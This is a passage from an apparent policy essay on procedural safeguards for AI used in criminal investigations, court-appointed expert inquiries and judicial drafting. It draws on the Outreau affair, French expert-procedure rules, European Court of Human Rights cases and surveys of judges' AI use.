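An AI investigator has no career to protect, but an instruction to find evidence against the owner could narrow its search as effectively as ambition narrows a person's. In the warehouse case, the police could require the system to work as follows:

1. It logs every hypothesis, who proposed it and when. The list must include explanations on which the suspect is innocent, such as faulty wiring or a dismissed employee with a grudge. The suspect or his lawyer can add others.
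2. Before searching, it writes down what would count against each hypothesis. If the owner lit the fire himself, for example, his phone shouldn't have been forty miles away.
3. It looks for that evidence. This applies to the innocent explanations too, so it also checks whether an electrician had recently passed the wiring.
4. It logs the exact terms of every search, including those that found nothing.
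5. It reports what it did not search and why, for instance because a neighbour's camera had already recorded over the footage.
6. A human decides whether to take any step that intrudes on someone's privacy, and records the reasons for a refusal.

English practice offers a good model for the fifth instruction. When the police want to charge a suspect before they have all the evidence, the Crown Prosecution Service tells them to list the outstanding lines of inquiry, the material they expect to obtain, its likely effect on the case and a target date. A system could update such a list throughout an investigation.

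The sixth is there because AI makes searching easier without making it less intrusive. Reading the dismissed employee's private messages invades his privacy just as much if a machine does it in a minute. The police would still need an identifiable reason to suspect him.

Even a balanced log may consist largely of pointless searches, and it can't include an explanation nobody thought of, so the suspect needs a way to add one. The police may have good reason to withhold the log during the investigation, in case the suspect destroys evidence, but the defence should receive it early enough to investigate any gaps before trial.

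### Testing the search on both sides

To find out what a system overlooks, the police need a file in which experts have already marked all the relevant evidence. Suppose the file contains 40 incriminating items and 10 exculpatory ones, scattered among thousands of irrelevant pages. The table shows how three imaginary systems might perform.

| System | Incriminating items found | Exculpating items found | Found overall |
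|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 82% |
| B | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 82% |
| C | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 80% |

System A's overall score of 82 percent does not show that it missed half the evidence in the suspect's favour. System B has the same score but is far safer to use. System C scores only two points lower, yet it would put an innocent suspect at serious risk.

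System A's gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If it had missed nine of the 50 items at random, it would have missed five or more of the exculpating ones only about 1 percent of the time. But ten items are too few to measure how often it misses exculpating items, and the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent. Twenty such files, with 200 exculpating items in total, would narrow the range to roughly seven percentage points either way, if the items can be treated as independent.

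The gap might also arise because the exculpating items were harder to spot. The testers could check this by naming a different suspect in the same file. Footage of a tall man leaving the warehouse incriminates a tall suspect and helps to clear a short one. If the system reports the footage when the suspect is tall but omits it when he is short, difficulty in spotting it can't explain the omission.

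The testers should also count false alarms, because a system could find all ten exculpating items by flagging half the file. They should record whether it found the most important item, since one solid alibi can outweigh everything else. Some of the evidence should be outside the file, so that the test measures how well the system investigates as well as how well it reads. For example, a receipt might mention a taxi, and the system would pass only if it proposed asking the taxi firm for its records.

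### The systems police already use

Police and prosecutors mostly use AI to sort material they already have. Britain's Serious Fraud Office used it to pick out confidential legal documents during its bribery investigation of Rolls-Royce. In 2024 Avon and Somerset Police tested Söze, a system that reads through the evidence in complex cases. It reportedly went through 27 cases in 30 hours, which might have taken a person 81 years. But a system could work that fast and still miss half the exculpatory evidence.

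Other tools produce new material for the file. Axon's Draft One, which American police forces began using in 2024, drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio. As first sold, it didn't keep the AI's original draft, so nobody could check what the officer had changed. California has since required its police to keep that draft. American prosecutors have also relied in many cases on an investigative product that proved unreliable.

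It is unclear whether any supplier or police force has published separate results for incriminating and exculpating evidence. A force could produce them from old files, much as the US veterans' department could test its software on claims returned for a poor search. The force would choose cases in which a trial collapsed or a court overturned a conviction because the police had overlooked evidence, and remove everything written after the mistake came to light. These files would overrepresent mistakes that somebody noticed, so the force would still need some prepared files.

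## Preventing tunnel vision: the Outreau affair

In Outreau, a town on France's northern coast, four adults abused children, and the courts wrongly put thirteen other people on trial with them. The investigating judge had a duty to look for evidence for and against every suspect. But he and most of the officials who checked his work showed tunnel vision, settling on one explanation early and then seeking or interpreting evidence to fit it. The case is so well documented that outsiders can follow the investigators' mistake almost interview by interview.

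The fullest account is Vallini and Houillon's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006). They led a parliamentary commission that heard 221 people, including the judge, and obtained the whole court file.

### From four abusers to seventeen defendants

In December 2000 a judge stopped Thierry Delay and Myriam Badaoui from seeing their sons because social workers suspected sexual abuse. Police arrested the couple two months later. The case went to Fabrice Burgaud, an investigating judge who had finished his training only the previous September. Badaoui and two neighbours, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque, confessed. Badaoui and the children accused many other people, including a taxi driver, a bailiff and a priest. By June 2001 the local prosecutor was telling his superiors that the abusers were clearly making films to sell, although the file contained no proof.

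Seventeen people went on trial at Saint-Omer in 2004. Two of the four real abusers withdrew their accusations during the trial, and in July the court acquitted seven defendants and convicted ten. The four abusers did not appeal their sentences of four to twenty years. The other six appealed, and a Paris court acquitted them all in December 2005. Twelve of the thirteen innocent defendants had spent a combined total of nearly 26 years in detention. Another suspect, François Mourmand, had died in prison in June 2002 while awaiting trial.

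### Why the accusers agreed

Investigators found almost no physical evidence against the thirteen, so the case depended on testimony. Burgaud tested the accusations in "confrontations", in which a suspect and an accuser answer questions in the same room. In 14 of the 17 confrontations, he brought in several accusers at once. He usually began by reminding Badaoui of her earlier statement and asking her to confirm it. The suspect denied it. Burgaud then turned to Grenon and Delplanque, who mostly agreed with Badaoui in vaguer terms. Finally, he asked the suspect why three people in separate prisons, who couldn't have conferred, gave the same account.

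An innocent suspect could not explain why the accusers agreed. Vallini and Houillon's explanation is that the second and third accusers had just heard the first. When Badaoui said that one man always wore a tracksuit, Grenon said he often did, and Delplanque agreed. Some of the accused had also been able to read the file, and one of the Delay boys lived across the street from another child in the case.

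Burgaud explained that he had wanted the people in the room to challenge each other. Separate confrontations would have meant about fifty meetings and longer detention for the suspects. Lawyers for at least five suspects asked for them anyway, and he refused. His successor, Cyril Lacombe, refused again the day after he officially took up the post. He told one suspect that nothing justified "new" separate confrontations, although hardly any had taken place.

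Burgaud also repeated questions until he got a different answer. In an interview in October 2001, Delplanque said he didn't know two of the men Badaoui had accused. Burgaud asked whether he was afraid of them, whether they had threatened him, and whether he was really certain. By the end of the interview, Delplanque had accused both.

Expecting guilt can be enough to produce this kind of questioning. In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) had 52 people question 52 others about a mock theft, which only some of the suspects had committed. The researchers led some interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and others that most were innocent. Those who expected guilt asked more questions that assumed it, and they put the most pressure on innocent suspects. Neutral observers thought that suspects questioned by these interrogators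 sounded more defensive. The questioning had therefore produced apparent evidence of guilt, although nobody in the experiment risked prison.

### A test the main witness failed

In January 2002 a young suspect, Daniel Legrand, wrote to Burgaud that Delay had murdered a Belgian girl. Burgaud read the letter to Badaoui and asked if it was true. She confirmed it and described the girl's clothes, including a white rabbit on her top. Police searched with diggers and a helicopter but found no body, and Belgium had no record of a missing girl who matched. In February Legrand admitted that he had invented the murder. He wanted to expose Badaoui as a liar, and he had noticed that Grenon had confessed and gone free.

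Burgaud's main witness had now confirmed a false story in detail, which gave him an excellent test of her reliability. Belgian police wrote in March that she said yes to whatever anyone put to her. Burgaud did not reconsider her other accusations. In April he moved the murder into a separate case, so the defence lawyers lost access to that part of the file. Some of them believed he did this to save the main case. Vallini and Houillon suggest that he may also have been in a hurry, because he was about to leave for a new post in Paris.

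Burgaud dealt with other contradictions similarly. Legrand's father had a large cyst on his face until an operation in October 1998, but none of the three adult accusers remembered anything unusual about his face. Burgaud later suggested to Badaoui that the father had been absent from 1997 until after the operation, and she agreed. The children had also accused a man too disabled to dress or undress himself. The prosecutor and the judge dropped the case against him because of his mental condition, but did not treat the accusation as a reason to doubt the children's other statements.

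### Psychological reports in place of evidence

The judges ordered 84 psychiatric and psychological reports in three years. Burgaud asked psychologists whether the accusers were "credible" and whether the suspects had the traits of sexual abusers. One psychologist found all sixteen children she examined credible. Another found abusers' traits in most of the eighteen suspects. His list had thirteen traits, including emotional immaturity and difficulties in relationships, and two were enough for such a finding. The psychiatrists found such traits in none of the suspects, and one psychiatrist told the commission that abusers have no specific traits. For three suspects, the prosecutor's final submissions and the order sending the case to trial cited the psychologist's finding and left out the psychiatrists'.

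Two other psychologists doubted what a child had said, but this did not affect the investigation. When a lawyer asked that one of them examine his client, Burgaud replied that suspects may not choose their experts. He refused every request for a second opinion, and every appeal against these refusals failed. The defence received one report on Badaoui more than eleven months after the psychologist filed it.

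The word "credible" was part of the problem. A psychologist may be able to say that a child doesn't habitually make things up, but a judge can easily take this to mean that a particular accusation is true. In May 2005 the justice ministry told judges to stop using the term. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport du groupe de travail chargé de tirer les enseignements du traitement* (2005), written by a working group after the first trial, had already criticised the misuse of psychologists' reports. It also called for more training in interviewing children, because the national police course, which taught officers to ask short, open questions, had only sixty places a year. The group decided not to question the magistrates in the case because an appeal was pending, so it could say little about why they had been so sure.

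### Sixty magistrates, one file

A defence lawyer told the commission that sixty magistrates had seen the file and none had raised the alarm. The prosecutor approved every extension of the inquiry that Burgaud asked for. In March 2003 Lacombe signed a 93-page order sending the case to trial, a week after the prosecutor had submitted his own version. Lacombe's text was nearly identical and repeated a typing error. Both documents accused one man of abusing his son before the boy was born. The presiding judge at the appeal trial said that 95 percent of such orders copy the prosecutor.

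Since 2001 a separate judge had decided whether to detain suspects, so that a second person would look at each case. In Outreau these judges initially detained every suspect but one. One of them, Maurice Marlière, told Burgaud that he disliked the group confrontations, but he had no power to stop them and thought the law barred him from examining the facts. Judges had to decide prisoners' applications for release on the papers alone, without meeting the prisoner.

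Prisoners could appeal to a panel of three judges, which heard about 25 cases at a sitting. For seven of the accused, the panel upheld 60 of the 67 detention rulings it reviewed. One member asked the commission why she should go any further if she agreed with a colleague's reasoning. The copied order is stronger evidence of carelessness than the high rate of agreement, which could also mean that prosecutors and investigating judges had already dropped the weak requests.

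A German experiment suggests that reading the investigation file can influence even judges who go on to hear the witnesses. Bernd Schünemann, a criminal law scholar, gave 35 criminal judges the same simulated case, as described in his *Der Richter im Strafverfahren als manipulierter Dritter?* (2000). All 17 who had read the file beforehand convicted the defendant, compared with 8 of the 18 who had not. The sample was small, and the file leaned towards guilt, so some judges may have been responding to the extra evidence. But German judges are supposed to base the verdict on what they hear at trial.

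A hypothetical example shows why adding reviewers helps so little. Suppose investigators wrongly accuse 100 people. In 30 of these cases, the file contains a clue to the mistake, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it. In the other 70, the clue is missing because nobody looked for it. One reviewer catches 15 mistakes on average, three catch about 26, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 30. A second investigator who finds the missing clue in half of the other 70 cases catches 35.

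This calculation also assumes that the reviewers think independently. The Outreau file contained several clues, including the cyst and the invented murder, but sixty reviewers who rely on each other's conclusions may miss them almost as often as a single reviewer would.

### Who was to blame, and what France changed

According to the Assemblée nationale's *L'Assemblée au cœur des débats de société*, the commission found faults throughout the judicial process and rejected the idea that one magistrate's failings explained the affair. It made eighty proposals, including panels of investigating judges, recorded interrogations and tighter limits on detention. The council that disciplines French judges still reprimanded Burgaud in 2009.

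Other critics blamed the office of investigating judge. In 2009 a government committee under Philippe Léger, a former judge, recommended abolishing it and giving all investigations to prosecutors, partly because one person can't easily be both investigator and judge. Outreau is a weak argument for that change, since the prosecutor shared Burgaud's theory and wrote most of the order that sent the innocent defendants to trial. The government eventually dropped the plan.

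Parliament passed a more modest reform in March 2007. A suspect accused by several people can now ask to face each of them separately, and the judge can't refuse just because a group confrontation is planned. Police and investigating judges must normally record the questioning of suspects in the most serious cases. The order that ends an investigation must set out the evidence for and against each suspect. The law also gave the parties a right to comment on the appointment of experts.

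The most ambitious part of the law would have given each investigation to a panel of three judges, starting in 2010. Parliament postponed this several times, largely because France had too few judges, and repealed it in 2016 before it took effect. A weaker version remains, in which groups of investigating judges work at the same court and a second judge can join a difficult case even if the first refuses the help, as Burgaud did in 2002.

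Three judges might have questioned Badaoui more carefully, but they would still have worked from the same file and interviews. A panel works best if its members form their own views before discussing the case.

### Whether AI investigators fix on a first idea

AI systems can make a similar mistake when information arrives gradually. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 language models on tasks such as programming and mathematics, giving them the instructions either all at once or one piece at a time. The models scored 39 percent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. They often proposed a full answer too early and then relied on it as new details came in. They recovered nearly all of the lost performance when they received the same pieces in a single message.

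An AI investigator would also receive facts one at a time, so this is a real danger for it. The finding suggests a simple precaution, which is to give a new copy of the model everything collected so far, without the first copy's conclusions. However, the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the tasks had clear answers.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an investigation. The AI system had to diagnose 304 difficult medical cases, and it learned a symptom or test result only if it asked. In one version, a single model played five doctors, one of whom had to look for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggest tests that could disprove it. With OpenAI's o3, this version was right in about 80 percent of cases, hardly better than the 79 percent for o3 alone, but its tests cost about 70 percent less. The experiment doesn't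 show how much the doctor assigned to challenge the diagnosis contributed.

Finding contrary evidence may not be enough either, since the AI judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often listed it and then disregarded it.

None of these tests included a witness like Badaoui, who adapted her story to the questions. Researchers could add one by simulating a witness who knows a few true facts and agrees with any plausible suggestion. They would count the false details the AI investigator introduced through its questions and check whether it noticed that the witness never said no.

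### Comparing the remedies

A second investigator with a fresh file would receive the original accusations, documents and recordings, but not the first investigator's summaries or theory, and would then search independently. This is the best way to find evidence that nobody has looked for, as long as the second search starts early. By 2004, the experts who examined the Outreau children said they could not judge the children's statements because too much time had passed and too many people had assessed the children. An AI system could search phone or bank records a second time with little extra work. It shouldn't question a child again, so both investigators would have to share one carefully recorded interview.

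Using reviewers who don't know the first conclusion costs less. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier. The experts didn't recognise the prints, and a colleague told them the pair came from a famous mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their minds. Five people are too few to measure how common this is, but a court can avoid the risk by having software remove earlier rulings and the prosecutor's summary before a reviewer reads the file. A blind reviewer might well have noticed the cyst, but could not have found an alibi that was missing from the file.

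Requiring investigators to consider a rival hypothesis can also help, depending on how they use it. In *Prime Suspect* (2009), Barbara O'Brien gave people a mock police file. Those who had to name a suspect halfway through favoured evidence against that person. The bias was smaller if they also had to explain why they might be wrong, but naming additional suspects didn't reduce it. An AI investigator should therefore do more than list alternatives. In Outreau, the most useful rival hypothesis was that Badaoui would agree to anything. Investigators could have tested this months before Legrand's letter by asking her a harmless question about an event that never happened.

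A defence right to demand searches brings in people who know where to look. In May 2002 the taxi driver's lawyer asked Burgaud to check his client's alibi for the only specific date and place that Badaoui had given. The police confirmed the alibi, but the court still sent the driver for trial. Someone other than the investigator therefore needs to rule on refused demands and consider how the results affect the rest of the case. The right also depends on an active lawyer. Thierry Dausque, one of the men acquitted on appeal, faced his accusers without one, and for a suspect in his position the second search would have to be automatic.

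## Letting the parties take part: the contradictoire principle in expert inquiries

In the Outreau investigation, the defence waited more than eleven months for one psychologist's report on the main accuser. When it arrived, the lawyers could only criticise a finished text. French civil courts try to prevent this with the contradictoire principle, which requires that each party be able to know about and discuss everything that may influence the decision.

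French Business Law's *Article 16 of the French Code of civil procedure* gives the rule in English. The judge must follow the contradictoire principle and make the parties follow it too. The judge may use one side's arguments and documents only if the other side had a chance to debate them. The same applies to the judge's own ideas about the law, so a judge who thinks a clause in a roofing contract is void must ask both sides about it before relying on that view in the judgment.

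### How a French expert inquiry works

A judge may order a full inquiry only if neither of two simpler options is enough. A court fact sheet, *Quelle expertise judiciaire en matière d’évaluation des préjudices économiques* (2024), describes both. In the first, a technician records what is there, such as the size of a damp patch, without giving an opinion, and the contradictoire principle doesn't apply. In the second, a technician gives a short opinion, sometimes orally in court, on a purely technical question that needs no complex investigation.

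The order names the expert, lists the questions and sets a deadline, and may reflect the parties' suggestions. The judge also decides who pays an advance on the fee. If nobody pays in time, the appointment normally lapses, so the fact sheet advises charging whoever has most to gain from the inquiry. According to French Business Law's *Article 263 of the French Code of civil procedure*, a party can appeal against the order straight away, but only for a serious reason and with permission from the president of the appeal court. The judge can call the expert and the parties to a meeting to settle the questions and the timetable, though this rarely happens.

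From then on the expert runs the inquiry. He must summon the parties when he inspects a site or questions someone, and check that each side has received every document he relies on. If a party holds documents back, the expert tells the judge, who settles the matter and can give him more time.

The fact sheet recommends that judges require a draft report or summary and give the parties at least a month to reply. Under French Business Law's *Article 276*, the expert must consider their comments and state in the report what he did about them. He can set a deadline and ignore later comments unless there is a serious reason for the delay. A party's last written comments must briefly repeat the earlier ones, or the earlier ones no longer count. The Tribunal administratif de Nouvelle-Calédonie explains that a 2023 decree requires experts in administrative courts to collect comments on their intended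 conclusions, although they don't have to write a draft.

The final report names anyone who helped the expert and includes any opinion he obtained from a specialist in another field. A party who still disagrees can challenge the report in court but may not get a second inquiry. Bruit.fr, a French information site about noise, describes a case in which companies objected to an expert's methods, measurements and conclusions. Because they offered no new facts, the court refused a second inquiry and left their criticisms to the judge deciding the main dispute. Comments on the draft may therefore be a party's best chance to change the result.

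### When commenting at trial is too late

In January 1981 Jocelyne Mantovanelli, who was 20, went to hospital in Nancy with an infected thumb. Over the next year she had repeated operations, then developed jaundice and died in March 1982. Her parents blamed halothane, an anaesthetic the hospital had given her eleven times, and sued. Their case later reached the European Court of Human Rights as *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997).

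The administrative court in Nancy asked an expert whether the hospital had used halothane in line with accepted practice. He interviewed five members of the hospital's staff, including the anaesthetist and the surgeon who had performed the last operation. French law required him to tell the parents the dates of the interviews, but he didn't, and his report cited documents they had never seen. He found that the hospital had used the drug properly. The parents asked for a new report. The court agreed that the expert had broken the rules, but it dismissed their claim because they hadn't disputed the facts he reported.

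The European Court of Human Rights held by five votes to four that the proceedings were unfair. It said parties have no general right to attend an expert's interviews or see every document he uses. But here the expert had to answer the same question as the domestic court, whose judges lacked the medical knowledge to check his work. His report was therefore likely to have a "preponderant influence" on their view of the facts. The parents could have commented effectively only before he finished it, and involving them would have been easy, since he was only interviewing people and reading documents.

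Three of the dissenting judges replied that the parents had more than three years to challenge the report before the judgment, perhaps with help from a doctor of their own. The fourth, Louis-Edmond Pettiti, thought the French court would almost certainly have ordered a second report if the parents had filed a scientific opinion that seriously challenged the first. The dissenters have a point, because the parents never explained what was wrong with the expert's medical reasoning. But the parents were on legal aid and may not have been able to afford a doctor. A doctor who read the report afterwards also could not have questioned the anaesthetist during the interview.

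The same reasoning would cover many uses of a court-appointed AI expert. A court would ask it technical questions that judges can't answer themselves, and the answer might well decide the case. The parties could also follow an AI system's work more easily than a human expert's, because software can record each search as it happens.

### How far the right goes

*Cangı and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), a later European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a Turkish gold mine. The mine's opponents attended a site visit with the Turkish court's experts in October 2009 and submitted 23 questions that day, including how much cyanide would escape into the air. The Turkish court gave the experts only its own questions. The experts then relied heavily on assessments that others had prepared for the mining company, which the court never sent to the opponents.

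The European Court of Human Rights found no breach in the refusal to pass on the opponents' questions, because national law may leave the questions to the court and the opponents hadn't argued that theirs could have decided the case. But it held that the national court should have sent them the assessments, even though they could have looked in the case file. It also repeated that only the parties can judge whether a document calls for a comment, even when the court obtained the information on its own initiative. By that reasoning, the Dutch judge who asked ChatGPT about solar panels should probably have shown the parties the exchange.

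Other rulings depend heavily on the facts. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Çöçelli and Others v. Türkiye* (2022), some of the experts' language could have raised doubts about their neutrality, but the procedure had enough safeguards to dispel them. *Separate Concurring Opinion of Judge De Gaetano*, from a Slovenian case, agrees that there was no violation but complains that one can read a lot into the test of whether proceedings "as a whole were fair". A court that appoints an AI expert can't be sure in advance how little participation would pass this test, so involving the parties early is safer.

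In criminal investigations, France gives parties more say over the questions put to experts than the European court requires. Parliament added article 161-1 to the code of criminal procedure in 2007, after the Outreau case. As the justice minister explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 56777*, the investigating judge sends the order appointing an expert to the prosecutor and the parties' lawyers. They have ten days to ask for different or additional questions, or for a second expert of their choice from the official lists. A judge who doesn't agree within ten days must give written reasons, and the party can appeal.

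In Outreau, a lawyer could have used this right to object when the judge asked psychologists whether a child was "credible". The parties can also ask the judge to have the expert do particular research or hear a named person who has technical information. After the report, they have at least fifteen days to comment on it or request another. But the order goes to lawyers, so the rule does little for a suspect who doesn't have one.

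### What the parties would need to see

When the fact-finder is an AI, the parties should receive the model's name and version, its full instructions, the documents and other sources it used, and its search log. The instructions matter because a small omission can change the answer, as when Judge Deahl asked ChatGPT about a dog in a hot car without mentioning the shade.

The gold mine case suggests a limit on which documents a court must send to the parties. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the company's assessments weren't general information or academic sources that the public could know about. A court might therefore not have to send a published building standard, but it should send a manufacturer's private test report.

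A model also draws on its training, for which there may be no document to send the parties. Human experts don't list every textbook they have read either, but a lawyer can ask them where an idea comes from. A model asked the same question may invent a source. For every technical claim that matters to the result, a court could require a source that the parties can open, and ignore any such claim without one.

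A disclosure can be too long to be useful. Few people could check a 4,000-page log in a month, so the system should also produce an index that links each conclusion to the evidence for it.

Disclosing the model also makes it easier to manipulate, since a roofer could test different versions of his statement on it at home. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but it would also stop both sides from testing the system for mistakes. A better protection is to have a human expert inspect the roof, since the wording of the roofer's statement doesn't change where the roof leaks.

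### A leaking-roof dispute in ninety days

Suppose a homeowner sues a roofer because water drips into her bedroom a year after he replaced the tiles. He says the water comes in around an old chimney he never touched. The court appoints a roofing expert, who uses an AI system to search records and analyse measurements, and who signs the report. The table adapts the French stages to this case. The ten days for objections and the month for comments follow the French examples, and the other intervals are invented.

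| Day | Step | What the parties can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge issues the order, with the question, the model version and its instructions | Read all of it before the system starts |
| 10 | Deadline for objections to the order | Ask for a different question or a second expert |
| 20 | The judge rules on the objections | Read the reasons for any refusal |
| 25 | Meeting with the expert | Discuss the timetable and which records the system may search |
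| 40 | Deadline for documents | File their own and read the other side's |
| 45 | Site visit | Watch the expert spray the roof and measure the damp |
| 50 | Draft report, with sources and log | Check it against their own evidence |
| 80 | Deadline for comments | Object, and request further searches and up to three reruns each |
| 90 | Final report | Read the expert's answer to each objection |

The draft attributes the leak to the tiles. The roofer sees from the log that the system looked up his invoices but nothing about the house from before his work. He asks it to look for an old sale listing, and a photograph in the listing shows a brown stain beside the chimney. He also asks for a rerun that assumes the chimney was already leaking. The homeowner replies that the expert kept the chimney dry during the water test and the bedroom ceiling still got wet.

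The expert has to answer both of them. He might conclude that the tiles cause the present leak and that the stain came from an older leak. If the roofer had first seen the report at trial, the homeowner might already have repaired the roof, making it impossible to repeat the water test.

The parties' deadlines take up 55 of the 90 days: ten for objections, fifteen for documents and thirty for comments. Even an instant analysis would save only part of the other 35 days. The court could shorten the thirty days for comments, but a homeowner without a lawyer would probably need all of them.

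### Checking the explanation

The right to an answer is of little use if the explanation doesn't give the reasons that actually produced the conclusion. A language model can write a sensible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* points out that parties and appeal courts can scrutinise a decision only if each step in it is justifiable. (The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI.) The log helps only partly, because it shows what the system looked up but not how much weight each item had.

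The expert can test an explanation by changing the evidence it cites. For example, if the explanation cites the water test as the reason for identifying the tiles as the cause, the expert can remove the test results and rerun the analysis. If the system still identifies the tiles just as often, the test may not have been the real reason. But other evidence, such as a photograph of a cracked tile, might be enough to support the same conclusion, so the expert may have to remove several items together.

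Human experts sometimes make up their reasons afterwards too, and the French rules don't prevent it. But an AI system may be easier to check on this point, because it can assess the roof again without one of the photographs, whereas a human expert can't forget having seen it.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

Reruns are only useful if the parties can tell the effect of a new assumption from chance. Suppose that when nothing is changed between runs, the system blames the tiles in 80 percent of them and the chimney in the rest. If the roofer could order five reruns and show the court only the one that suits him best, he would have about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one that blamed the chimney.

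The expert should therefore decide in advance how many times to repeat each analysis, and disclose every result. For example, each rerun the parties request could consist of 20 runs. If the system identifies the tiles as the cause in 16 of 20 runs at first, but in only 6 of 20 when it assumes that the chimney was already leaking, the assumption almost certainly makes a difference. A fall from 16 to 14 could easily be due to chance.

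Agreement between runs doesn't make the answer right. A system that mistakes a shadow for a crack may do so in all 20 runs. And if the answer is "the tiles" in 80 percent of runs, that doesn't mean there is an 80 percent chance that the tiles are at fault. The runs show how stable the system's answer is, so the parties still need evidence from the roof itself.

### A party without its own AI

The roofer's insurer might use its own AI to search the log for gaps overnight, while the homeowner reads it on her phone after work. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* suggests that large law firms may benefit from their private collections of data, but that access to models won't itself give some firms an advantage, since all of them can use the same ones. An insurer with thousands of old roof claims would know which objections had worked before.

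Formal equality could even make matters worse for the homeowner. If both sides may raise as many objections as they like, the insurer can generate three hundred, and the expert has to spend paid hours answering them. A limit on reruns helps, and the expert could group objections that make the same point. The court could also drop the French rule that a party's last comments must repeat the earlier ones, because someone without a lawyer may not know about it.

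The homeowner also needs help deciding what to ask. The court's own system couldn't advise her in confidence, so the court could pay for an hour with an independent adviser, or give her a separate AI assistant that doesn't share her questions with the court. Without such help, she would be much like the Mantovanellis, with a right to object but nobody to tell her what was wrong with the report.

### Procedures that already let parties check

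In the American Arbitration Association's AI process, the parties can check and correct the system's summary of their claims before the system drafts the award. This lets them catch an argument that the summary omits or misstates, but not a mistake the system makes later when it weighs the evidence.

France has also made it easier for parties to organise an expert inquiry themselves. Under a decree of July 2025, they can choose the expert, define the task and agree on the fee (Vitali, 2025, *Le rôle renforcé de l'expert*). Until recently, French courts wouldn't decide a case on an out-of-court report alone, even if everyone had taken part. World Law Group's *Out-of-Court Expert Reports* says the new rules encourage inquiries that both sides agree to, but warns that the parties need strict written terms when no court is supervising. Two building companies could use such an agreement to try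 an expert who works with AI, with rules on logs and reruns. An unrepresented homeowner may not be able to use every version, since one type of agreement for preparing a case requires each party to have a lawyer, according to the national body for French lawyers (CNB, 2025).

In Schwartz's plan for discovery disputes, the parties check the AI's proposed ruling. She points out that judges already receive draft rulings from their research attorneys, and says the main difference in her plan is that the parties can see and contest the draft. California's rules tell judges to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material, and she argues that review by both parties, testing of the system, and a judge's decision on every objection could together meet this requirement. If the judge had to check the whole draft first, the plan would save little time. Her plan leaves out people without lawyers. This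 check would fail for them, because a tenant who raises no objection may not have understood the ruling.

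## Using AI on the judge's side

In Schwartz's plan for discovery disputes, both parties see the AI's draft before the judge rules. Some judges in Los Angeles can already use an AI assistant to draft rulings without telling the parties, who then cannot point out what it missed.

### From the case file to a draft ruling

Suppose a 58-year-old engineer claims that her employer dismissed her because of her age. The employer asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and the two sides file 900 pages of emails and testimony. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, describes how three American judges use AI for work of this kind. In the engineer's case, the steps would be:

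1. The assistant produces a chronology. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says this would take his law clerks between half an hour and an hour.
2. It summarises each side's claims. Rodriguez would also upload all the evidence and ask for any remarks that appear discriminatory.
3. It looks up the relevant law, usually with links to the cases it cites.
4. It suggests questions for the hearing and points out weaknesses in the engineer's argument.
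5. It drafts a ruling. All three judges say they decide the case themselves before asking for a draft.

The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing a tool that can produce the draft earlier. In March 2026 it gave about half a dozen civil judges access to Learned Hand, which summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, which the judge can still change. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that the contract costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027. Judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it. State rules require them to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but don't require disclosure.

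Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that a draft written before the judge has taken a position "greatly influences" that position. A judge outside the pilot told the newspaper that even a draft the judge rejects becomes a reference point. The court's spokesman replied that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with summaries and drafts. That doesn't answer Hochman's objection, because he said a clerk's early draft has the same effect.

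### How many judges use AI

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, including Rodriguez, emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Just over 60 percent of those who replied had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one daily or weekly.

Legal research was the most common use of AI among the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, at 30 percent, followed by document review, at 15.5 percent. Five judges used AI to inform decisions and two used it to make them. In answer to another question, about a quarter of judges said they had no official policy on whether their staff could use AI.

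Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, which would make the figures too high. But judges reported more use by their staff than by themselves, and some didn't know what their staff did. A judge who asks for a chronology may also think of it only as document review, although it can easily inform the decision too.

### How a summary shapes the facts

In *AI and the Judicial System* (2025), Richard Niall, the chief justice of Victoria in Australia, notes that in a common-law court the parties select the evidence. A judge-side assistant then selects again from that evidence. It can influence the engineer's case in at least three ways.

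The judge's AI assistant may select the wrong material. If the judge asks for discriminatory remarks, the assistant might find an email joking about the engineer's age but leave out a spreadsheet showing that everyone the company dismissed was over 55. The spreadsheet contains no remarks, but it could be stronger evidence.

Where a chronology starts matters too. If it starts with the engineer's poor performance review in March, her dismissal in June looks like the natural result. If it starts in January, when a new manager asked for a list of staff close to retirement, the review looks more like an excuse.

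Finally, the wording of the question in the summary affects where the judge looks. The judge will turn to the reviews if the question is "Was her work good enough?" and to the manager if it is "Why did the company review only its older engineers?"

Every sentence in such a summary could be accurate, so a judge who checked each citation would find nothing wrong. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools, calls choices of this kind "micro-judgments" and accepts that badly designed AI can hide them. It also cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges whose decisions were affected by framing and by anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number or opinion one sees). Judicial experience therefore doesn't seem to be enough protection.

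### Tests of AI checks and summaries

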